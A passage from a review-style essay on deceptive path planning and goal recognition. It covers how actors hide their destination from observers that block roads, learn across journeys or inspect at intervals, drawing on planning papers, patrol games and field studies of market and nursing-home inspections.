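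The solution gives a policy directly. If the expected number of turns at a junction is 0.3 to the left and 0.7 to the right, the actor turns left 30 per cent of the time.

### How the observer forms its belief

The belief formula also comes from Savas and colleagues. Their observer expects the actor to prefer cheap routes but to move somewhat randomly. Its belief in a goal is approximately proportional to

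P(G) · e^(V(s, G) − V(s₀, G))

P(G) is the prior probability of goal G, s₀ is the starting position and s is the current one. V is higher when the goal is easier to reach, and its scale depends on how efficient the observer expects the actor to be.

Suppose each step towards an exit in the airport hall raises V by 1 for that exit, and each step away lowers it by 1. After a traveller's first step to the right, the observer gives the right-hand exit a probability of 0.88. If the observer expects her to wander, so that a step changes V by only 0.2, the probability is 0.60.

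An observer that expects completely random movement learns nothing from the route, so the actor can't mislead it. Savas and colleagues show this on a grid where every step costs 10. As they raise the expected randomness, the actor at first moves closer to the decoy to remain convincing. Once their randomness parameter reaches 20, she takes the shortest route. In the road example, a rival who ignores the courier's route and closes a road at random delays her by 5 minutes on average, and a detour would only add to the delay.

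Savas and colleagues also tested their planner on people. In one study, 320 participants each saw between 25 and 90 per cent of a route on a 9-by-9 grid and guessed which of two goals it was heading for. The planner's routes led to wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest route, and twice as often as routes from an earlier method that improves a path by small local changes. In a second study, with 240 participants and four possible goals, the planner misled people significantly more than the strategy of visiting the nearest decoy first. It did no better than the earlier method at making people's first guess wrong, but it was significantly better at keeping the true goal out of their top two guesses.

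The test statistics printed for the first study match the design of the second, so they may have been copied by mistake, though the reported differences in guesses are large. The studies suggest that routes planned against this formula can mislead people. But the participants only had to guess, and someone deciding which road to close may think harder about whether a route is a trick.

Savas and colleagues also give an example with real traffic speeds in Manhattan, where a deadline limits the deception. When the actor needs an 80 per cent chance of arriving within 30 minutes, the planner sends her straight to her goal, but when the limit is 40 minutes, it sends her towards the decoy first.

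### Two grids and three kinds of planner

Suttle and colleagues tested their method on two grids, called A and B here. Each has a start, a true goal, decoys, fixed obstacles and several marked places where the observer can add one more obstacle. Every move has the same cost.

The paper compares both versions of its planner with three others. Two are Savas and colleagues' exaggeration and ambiguity planners, which ignore the observer's power to intervene. The third is a cautious planner that minimises the actor's cost under the worst intervention the observer could make. It is guaranteed to reach the true goal, but it can't accept less protection in exchange for a shorter route.

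On grid A, an obstacle on the right leaves the actor's shortest route open. The new planners head right early on to get the observer to put the obstacle there. The exaggeration version still does this with γ at 0.95, and the ambiguity version does it at both 0.8 and 0.95. The older planners take the shortest route, except for the ambiguity planner with γ at 0.5.

On grid B, the observer can make only the top two goals harder to reach. The new planners ignore the other goals. The older exaggeration planner detours towards goals in the lower half, as does the older ambiguity planner when γ is 0.5. These detours lengthen the journey without changing where the observer puts its obstacle. On both grids, the new planners' routes are close to the cautious planner's when γ is low.

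To measure the effect of an intervention, Suttle and colleagues had each actor follow its planned route until a set time. The observer then placed the obstacle that looked best given its belief, and the actor took the shortest remaining route to its goal. The score was the total length of the journey divided by the length of the shortest original route. A score of 1.25, for example, means detours and delays made the journey 25 per cent longer than that route.

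They averaged the scores over ten values of γ and repeated the test for different intervention times. Each grid has a period when the observer's belief changes a lot with the actor's position and the obstacle can greatly increase the actor's costs. They call this the critical deception window.

| | Grid A | Grid B |
|---|---|---|
| Critical deception window | Steps 1 to 5 | Steps 19 to 30 |
| New planners against older exaggeration, inside the window | Better | Much better |
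| New planners against older ambiguity, inside the window | Better | Usually better until step 26, then worse |
| New planners against the cautious planner, inside the window | Better or similar | Better or similar |
| New planners against the older planners, outside the window | Worse | Mixed |

The results support planning for the intervention if the observer is likely to act during the window, but the extra deception may be wasted outside it. On grid A, the older planners probably did better outside the window because they usually took the shortest route, and an obstacle placed after step 5 made little difference to the cost.

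Two hand-made grids are too few to show how often such a window occurs or how long it usually lasts, and Suttle and colleagues call for more thorough experiments and further study of these windows. The averages combine cautious and adventurous settings of γ, so they don't show how well a designer could do by choosing γ for a particular grid. For the same reason, the spread around each average is a poor guide to how much results would vary on new maps.

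The observer in these tests chose its obstacle using the same belief formula that the actor had planned against, and it could not choose when to act. A real observer might use a different formula, or wait until the actor had committed to a route but could still be obstructed.

### An observer that expects deception

A rival who expects feints would interpret the courier's route differently. Suppose the harbour and the station are equally likely destinations, and she has to turn towards one of them before he closes a road. Turning towards the wrong one first adds 3 minutes to her trip.

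If the rival always closes the road she turns towards, an honest turn delays her by 10 minutes and a false one by 3. If he always closes the other road, an honest turn doesn't delay her at all. His best strategy is to close the road she turns towards 65 per cent of the time. An honest turn then delays her by 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 minutes on average, and a false one by 3 + 0.35 × 10 = 6.5 minutes.

The courier's best reply is to make a false turn half the time, so that her turn gives the observer no information. Neither side can then do better by changing its strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

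Suppose instead that both routes begin on the same road and she can stay on it until he acts. Staying ambiguous then adds nothing to her journey:

| What the courier does | Average loss if he trusts her route | Average loss if he expects feints |
|---|---|---|
| Turns towards her real goal | 10 | 6.5 |
| Turns towards the false goal first | 3 | 6.5 |
| Stays on the shared road | 5 | 5 |

A feint works best against a rival who trusts her route, but staying ambiguous works best against one who doesn't.

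*Deceptive Path Planning*, by Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in a larger game. An attacker moves towards one of two goals, and for each unit of distance it travels, a defender permanently adds a unit of defence to one of the goals. The attacker wants as few units as possible at its real goal, but a long detour gives the defender more to place.

The defender starts with the goal that was more likely before the attacker moved. If a step brings the attacker closer to that goal than it has ever been, the defender defends that goal with a probability equal to the new progress divided by the length of the step. Otherwise it defends the other goal. For example, if a step of length 2 brings the attacker 1 unit closer than before, the defender defends the more likely goal with probability one half. Retreating and then covering the same ground doesn't count as new progress.

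Under this rule, an attacker heading for the more likely goal always faces an expected defence at least equal to its starting distance from that goal, so deception can't reduce its cost. Deception can help an attacker heading for the less likely goal, and that attacker may share part of its route with the other one.

At equilibrium, an attacker heading for the more likely goal sometimes follows the other goal's route, so that a defender who sees an attacker on that route finds both goals equally likely. If the goals have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the attacker does this two thirds of the time, because 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4.

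On a 10-by-10 grid, a defender that expected deception placed an average of 11.4 units at the true goal, while a trusting defender, which assumed the attacker was moving efficiently, placed 11. The averages were close, but the results for each goal differed widely. When the more likely goal was the true one, the defender that expected deception placed 15 units there and the trusting defender placed 8.33. When the less likely goal was the true one, they placed 6 and 15. The attacker used the strategy designed for the defender that expected deception against both, and it might have done better against the trusting defender if it had planned for it.

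Rostobaya and colleagues then tested 20-by-20 grids with different densities of obstacles, using 200 grids for each density. Against the suspicious defender, ambiguity worked better than exaggeration, though neither worked as well as the equilibrium strategy. In an open grid, the trusting defender did just as well as the suspicious one. Adding obstacles reduced the average benefit of deception but made it vary more, because some obstacles forced the routes to separate early while others kept them together for longer.

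These results don't transfer directly to Suttle and colleagues' observer, which places one obstacle instead of building up defences throughout the journey. But they suggest that the exaggeration version of Suttle and colleagues' method would lose much of its advantage against an observer that expected it. Suttle and colleagues cite earlier work on games in which both sides plan strategically, but note that equilibrium strategies remain hard to compute. Their linear programs avoid computing an equilibrium by fixing how the observer reasons. Rostobaya and colleagues' game is easier to solve partly because it has only two goals and every move has a predictable result.

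### Learning the goal before blocking the road

An observer with more than one barrier could use the first to learn the goal and the second to delay the actor. Suppose the courier is on the shared road, where the rival can delay her by only 5 minutes on average. He first blocks the shared road, which forces her to turn left or right without lengthening either route. If she turns toward her real goal and he believes her, he can then close the road to that goal and delay her by 10 minutes.

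If the courier realises what he is doing, she can make a false turn. Since a false turn takes her 3 minutes, they are back in the equilibrium where she loses 6.5 minutes on average. The first barrier therefore adds 5 minutes to her loss if she is honest, but only 1.5 if both sides play the equilibrium.

The benefit of learning depends on how much a false turn costs. If it costs c minutes, with c no more than 10, her average loss at equilibrium is

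5 + c/2

If feinting delays the deceptive driver by 10 minutes, she gains nothing from it, and the first barrier is as useful as it would be against an honest driver. The observer should therefore choose a barrier where a false reaction causes a long delay.

Learning first also takes time. Suppose the rival watches her turn and then has only a probability q of closing a road before she passes it. Against an honest driver, waiting is better than closing a road immediately if 10q is more than 5, so q has to be above 0.5. Against a courier who may feint, her average loss if he waits is (10q + 3)/2, so q has to be above 0.7. If he has only one barrier and uses it to learn, he has none left to delay her.

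Amato and Baisero's method, which balances gathering information against other tasks, could be adapted to this choice by making the delay the observer's reward. Gall and colleagues' search tree could also be used to value a first barrier by the delay that later barriers would cause. But both methods would need a new model of the actor, because neither accounts for an actor that feints in response to the observer's strategy.

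An observer with two barriers would also expose a weakness in how Suttle and colleagues tested their actors. After the first intervention, each actor stops deceiving and takes the most efficient route to its goal. Even a badly placed first barrier would therefore make the actor's next moves much more informative, and the observer could use them to place the second.

The actor might need to keep deceiving after the first barrier. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026) describes a planner that would make this easier because it repeatedly plans a short distance ahead. At each stage, it gives every possible short path a score, C, that combines progress and deception, with lower scores being better. It then picks a path at random, with probability proportional to e^(−λC). If λ is 1 and the only two paths score 4 and 5, the planner picks the one scoring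 4 about 73 per cent of the time. A lower λ makes the choice more random.

Before each new plan, the designer can change the false goals, the amount of deception or a time limit, so the actor could respond to a barrier without recomputing its whole route. However, Fang and colleagues model the observer as passive and assume it expects efficient movement. Their simulations therefore don't test whether the actor could keep its goal hidden from an observer that chooses where to put a second barrier.

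## Deceptive planners against observers that learn or look only at intervals

If the courier drives every day instead of just once, her rival can find out after each trip where she went and compare that with the way she first turned. The planner in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* doesn't account for this learning, because its observer always expects the actor to take a nearly optimal route.

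Suppose the rival starts by trusting the courier's first turn, as if he had already seen ten trips, nine honest and one with a feint. The courier then feints on every trip, and the rival adds each one to his count.

| Feints he has seen from her | Probability he gives to her next turn being honest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.30 |
| 90 | 0.09 |

After nine feints by the planner, the observer starts to predict her destination correctly. After 90, he can infer it from a false turn about as reliably as he could have from an honest one at the start. If she feints half the time instead, his estimate settles near one half and he learns nothing about her destination from her turns.

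### An observer that retrains after every journey

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, study a larger version of this contest, with the example of trucks that carry cash through a city. The actor crosses a grid to one of five candidate goals, and each journey goes as follows:

1. The actor travels all the way to its goal.
2. The observer sees only the first part of the path, a randomly chosen share between 40 and 60 per cent, and gives each goal a probability.
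3. Afterwards, the observer learns the whole path and the true goal, and updates its recogniser.
4. The actor learns what probabilities the observer gave, and updates its way of choosing routes.

The recogniser is a neural network that reads the actor's positions in order. Cao and colleagues first train it on shortest paths, so it begins by trusting the actor, like the rival. After each journey it makes one small correction:

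φ′ = φ − η · ∇L, where L = −log P(G\* | τ)

φ stands for the network's parameters, η for the size of the correction, τ for the path and G\* for the true goal. L measures how wrong the network was. It is 2.30 if the network gave the true goal a probability of 0.1, and 0.22 if it gave 0.8. The correction changes the parameters in the direction that reduces L fastest.

This observer controls only its model. It can't choose where to look or when to make its prediction, and it does nothing to change the actor's route. The study therefore tests deception against a passive observer that learns, not active recognition.

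### How the actor keeps up

The actor loses 1 for each straight step and about 1.4 for each diagonal one, and gains 100 for reaching its goal. It also earns a deception bonus of 100 × (1 − P), where P is the probability the observer assigned to the true goal. If we ignore discounting, ten extra straight steps are worthwhile when they lower P by more than 0.1. Another term in the objective favours routes that leave all five goals about equally likely.

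The simplest way for an actor to adapt is to adjust its policy a little after each journey. Cao and colleagues call such an actor naive, because it always adjusts to a recogniser that the observer is about to replace. If the courier knew her rival's count, she could avoid this problem by turning honestly as soon as he began to expect feints. A neural network that changes slightly after each journey can't switch so abruptly, so the observer may learn the new route before the network has finished switching to it.

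Their own planner, Deceptive Meta Planning (DeMP), adds a second kind of update. It starts from a stored policy and adapts it after each of two journeys. It then changes the stored policy so that the adapted version should be more deceptive, and starts the next two journeys from the changed policy. This is meant to produce a policy that adapts well to an observer that keeps learning, even if another policy would do better against the observer's current model.

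Cao and colleagues prove that an exact version of this second update would account for how the actor's path affects what the observer learns, so the actor could avoid routes that would teach the observer too much. Calculating that effect requires knowing how the observer learns, but the actor receives only the observer's predictions. Their update formula for DeMP leaves the effect out, and the program simplifies the formula further to save computation. The proof therefore doesn't explain why the version they tested works.

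### Results over 400 journeys

Cao and colleagues ran 400 journeys in a row and repeated the sequence 100 times. They compared DeMP with the naive actor, an honest actor, and two earlier deceptive planners, AM and DEAM, which use reinforcement learning to keep several goals plausible.

At first AM deceived the observer fairly well, because the observer had trained on shortest paths and had seen little deception. But AM's routes vary little, so the observer soon learned them. The probability the observer assigned to the true goal rose steadily for all four actors other than DeMP, and by the last journey it recognised their goals early in the path. DeMP kept that probability lowest throughout, on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares, although its routes were slightly longer.

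In a second test, a pirate tried to intercept the actor by heading for whichever goal the observer thought most likely. Cao and colleagues froze the actors' and observers' learning after 50, 200 and 400 journeys and ran 100 trials at each stage. The pirate caught every kind of actor more often as the observer gained experience, but it caught DeMP least often, and DeMP's capture rate rose the most slowly.

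DeMP's advantage may come more from varying its routes than from anticipating the observer. The naive actor's routes stayed close together over the 400 journeys, while DeMP's spread out. Cao and colleagues didn't include an actor that picks at random from several deceptive routes, which would have helped separate the two explanations. They did find that when DeMP revised its stored policy after every journey instead of every two, it performed about as badly as the naive actor.

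The paper is also unclear about whether the true goal changed between journeys. It describes drawing the goal at random before each journey, but also choosing a start and goal at the beginning of each experiment. The actor's policy takes only its current position as input, so it couldn't head for different goals from the same starting square, which suggests that the goal stayed the same. If so, the observer could have improved just by learning that the actor always went to the same place. That would exaggerate how much it learned about deceptive routes, though it could have improved the same way against DeMP.

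The actor also gets unusually good feedback. A real courier might notice which road her rival closed, but she wouldn't know what probability he had given each destination. With less feedback, she would adapt more slowly, and he would have more time to learn her routes.

### Learning from chosen looks

An observer that chooses where to look could learn from past deception to choose better. In the monitor example from Zhang and colleagues, the observer expected actors heading for green to trigger the monitor 80 per cent of the time. A deceptive actor triggered it only 10 per cent of the time, which lowered the observer's average belief that the actor was heading for green from 0.5 to 0.25.

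Suppose the observer gives its 80 per cent estimate the weight of ten past journeys and then learns the outcome of 20 more journeys to green, two of which triggered the monitor. Its new estimate is (8 + 2)/(10 + 20), or 33 per cent. A silent monitor now lowers its belief in green only to 0.43, and its average belief in green rises to 0.46.

More journeys would bring this figure closer to 0.5 but not above it, because the deceptive actor triggers the monitor equally often whichever goal it has. To do better than chance, the observer has to move the monitor. Cao and colleagues' observer would know where to put it, since it sees the whole path after each journey. An observer that sees only what its monitor reports knows that the actor avoids the branch square, but doesn't know which way it goes instead. It may have to try several other squares, including some that seem uninformative under its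 current model.

### Gaps between looks

Cao and colleagues' observer always makes its prediction around the middle of the journey, so the actor has no reason to hide its goal after that. An actor that knows when the observer looks can take the actions that would reveal its goal when the observer isn't looking.

Suppose the only road to the harbour crosses a bridge, and the courier takes six minutes to cross it. Her rival has a drone that can fly over the bridge once every ten minutes on average and always spots her if she is there. She can also see the drone. If it comes exactly every ten minutes, she can start crossing just after it passes and be off the bridge four minutes before it returns.

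Lin (2019), in *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter*, works out how to prevent this. A defender sends patrols round a perimeter, and an attacker can watch them for as long as he likes before starting an attack of known length. The defender times the patrols to detect an attack rather than to learn a goal, but the same mathematics applies to the bridge, where seeing the courier would also reveal her destination.

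The best schedule for the drone has a possible flight every six minutes, and the drone makes each one with probability 0.6, regardless of whether it made the earlier ones. The flights are still ten minutes apart on average. Whenever she starts, her crossing includes one possible flight, and having just seen the drone doesn't help her predict whether it will make the next one.

| When the drone flies | Chance of seeing her if she crosses at an arbitrary time | Chance of seeing her if she crosses just after it passes |
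|---|---|---|
| Every 10 minutes | 0.60 | 0 |
| At completely random times, 10 minutes apart on average | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Every 6 minutes with probability 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Completely random flights are less effective because they sometimes come close together, and a second sighting during the same crossing adds nothing.

Predictable flights can also mislead the rival. Suppose he thinks the harbour and the station are equally likely, and expects the drone to see a courier bound for the harbour on 60 per cent of trips. If the drone never sees her, he lowers the probability of the harbour to 0.29. With flights every ten minutes, she can avoid being seen on every trip to the harbour. With Lin's schedule, the probability he gives the harbour averages 0.71 when she is going there.

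This schedule depends on the rival knowing how long she needs to cross. If she can cross in five minutes, she can start just after the drone passes and finish before the next possible flight, so her chance of being seen falls from 60 per cent to zero. Completely random flights would still catch her 39 per cent of the time. A rival who isn't sure how fast she drives might prefer random flights, or plan for the shortest crossing she could make.

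Timing matters less when the drone looks often. Suppose the drone makes an average of 3.2 flights during each crossing, and each flight has an even chance of spotting her. If the flights are evenly spaced, she can arrange to meet only three, and the drone spots her with a probability of 0.88. Lin's schedule raises this only to 0.89.

### An observer that has to travel

Lin finds that an attacker gains nothing from seeing the patrols if the defender schedules them well. *The Uniformed Patroller Game* (Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas, 2019) reaches a different result for a single guard who must return to her base between visits. The attacker waits at one of the places she protects and can see when she is there.

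If an attack takes two periods, the attacker's best plan is to start in the second period after the patroller leaves his target. She must spend the first period at her base, from which she could come straight back, but by the second she may be at another place, too far away to return in time. To make this less certain, she sometimes stays at her base instead of visiting a place. With five places, her best strategy is to stay there 47 per cent of the time, which stops only 5.6 per cent of attacks. She could stop 20 per cent if the attacker couldn't see her. With many places, being visible cuts her success by a factor of four.

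The difference arises partly because Lin's defender can arrange the whole schedule in advance, whereas Alpern and colleagues' guard chooses each move without remembering where she has been. An active observer with one visible drone and several roads to watch may be more like the guard, because the courier can see from the drone's position which roads it can't reach soon.

A gap between looks does little harm if the actor can't do anything useful in it. In *Optimal Intermittent Sensing for Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Maity (2023) studies a pursuer who can look at a slower evader only a limited number of times. The evader sees the pursuer all the time and knows about the limit. The pursuer goes to where it last saw the evader, looks again on arrival, and repeats this until it is close enough to need no more looks. The gaps shorten as the pursuer closes in.

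Suppose a pursuer starts 100 metres from an evader and has to come within one metre to catch it. If the evader is half as fast as the pursuer, six looks are enough for the pursuer to catch it as quickly as if it had watched continuously. If the evader is 90 per cent as fast, the pursuer needs 43 looks. *A Pursuit-Evasion Differential Game with Strategic Information Acquisition* (2021) finds that a more manoeuvrable pursuer who pays for each look should also spread its looks over the whole chase.

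The observers in the patrol and pursuit games choose when to look, but they look to catch the evader or stop an attack, so these games don't test active recognition. For a goal recogniser, the corresponding rule would be to look often enough that the actor can't pass the point where its routes separate, or complete the revealing part of its journey, between two looks.

### How people respond to predictable inspections

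Inspectors who enforce rules also choose when to look, and field studies show that people do exploit predictable gaps between inspections. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomised trial in Chile, where the government bans sales of hake, an overfished species, every September. Inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others at unpredictable times, and the researchers sent secret shoppers to check whether vendors would still sell hake.

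Predictable visits were less effective, and so were frequent ones, because they let vendors learn the inspectors' habits faster. According to the earlier version of the paper, *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), many vendors hid their hake and sold it to shoppers who asked. They also kept hake on ice and claimed that fishermen had caught it in August, when catching it was still legal. An active observer may face the same problem, since each look that the actor notices reveals something about when and where the observer looks.

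*Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) studies inspections of American nursing homes. Inspectors arrive without warning, but about three quarters of visits come 40 to 60 weeks after the last one. The homes put less effort into care just after an inspection and more as the next becomes likely, and patients are more likely to die when effort is low. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi estimate that the threat of inspections saves 886 lives a year. Their model predicts that unpredictable timing would save 10 per cent more lives without more inspections.

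It would also leave regulators with 2.7 per cent less information about the homes in an average week, because some homes would go a long time without a visit. Perfectly regular inspections would give slightly more information than the present system but save 12.9 per cent fewer lives. These figures come from a model fitted to past behaviour, and the homes might respond differently to a real change. An observer that only wants to know an actor's goal might accept regular looks, but they become less informative if the actor prepares for them.

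Unpredictable timing isn't always best for motivating people either. Ball and Knoepfle's *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* analyses an employer who inspects a worker on a long project. Random inspections are best if the work mainly prevents breakdowns, and predictable ones if it mainly produces breakthroughs.

The Chilean trial also shows a risk for observers that learn from their own looks. An inspector who saw the stalls only on scheduled visits would have recorded more compliance than the secret shoppers found. Similarly, a recogniser trained on predictable looks would learn how actors behave when they expect to be seen. Cao and colleagues' observer avoids this because it receives the full path and the true goal after every journey. An observer without that information could make some hidden looks at random times and compare the results with its usual data, but it would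 have to give up some looks that are more informative according to its model.
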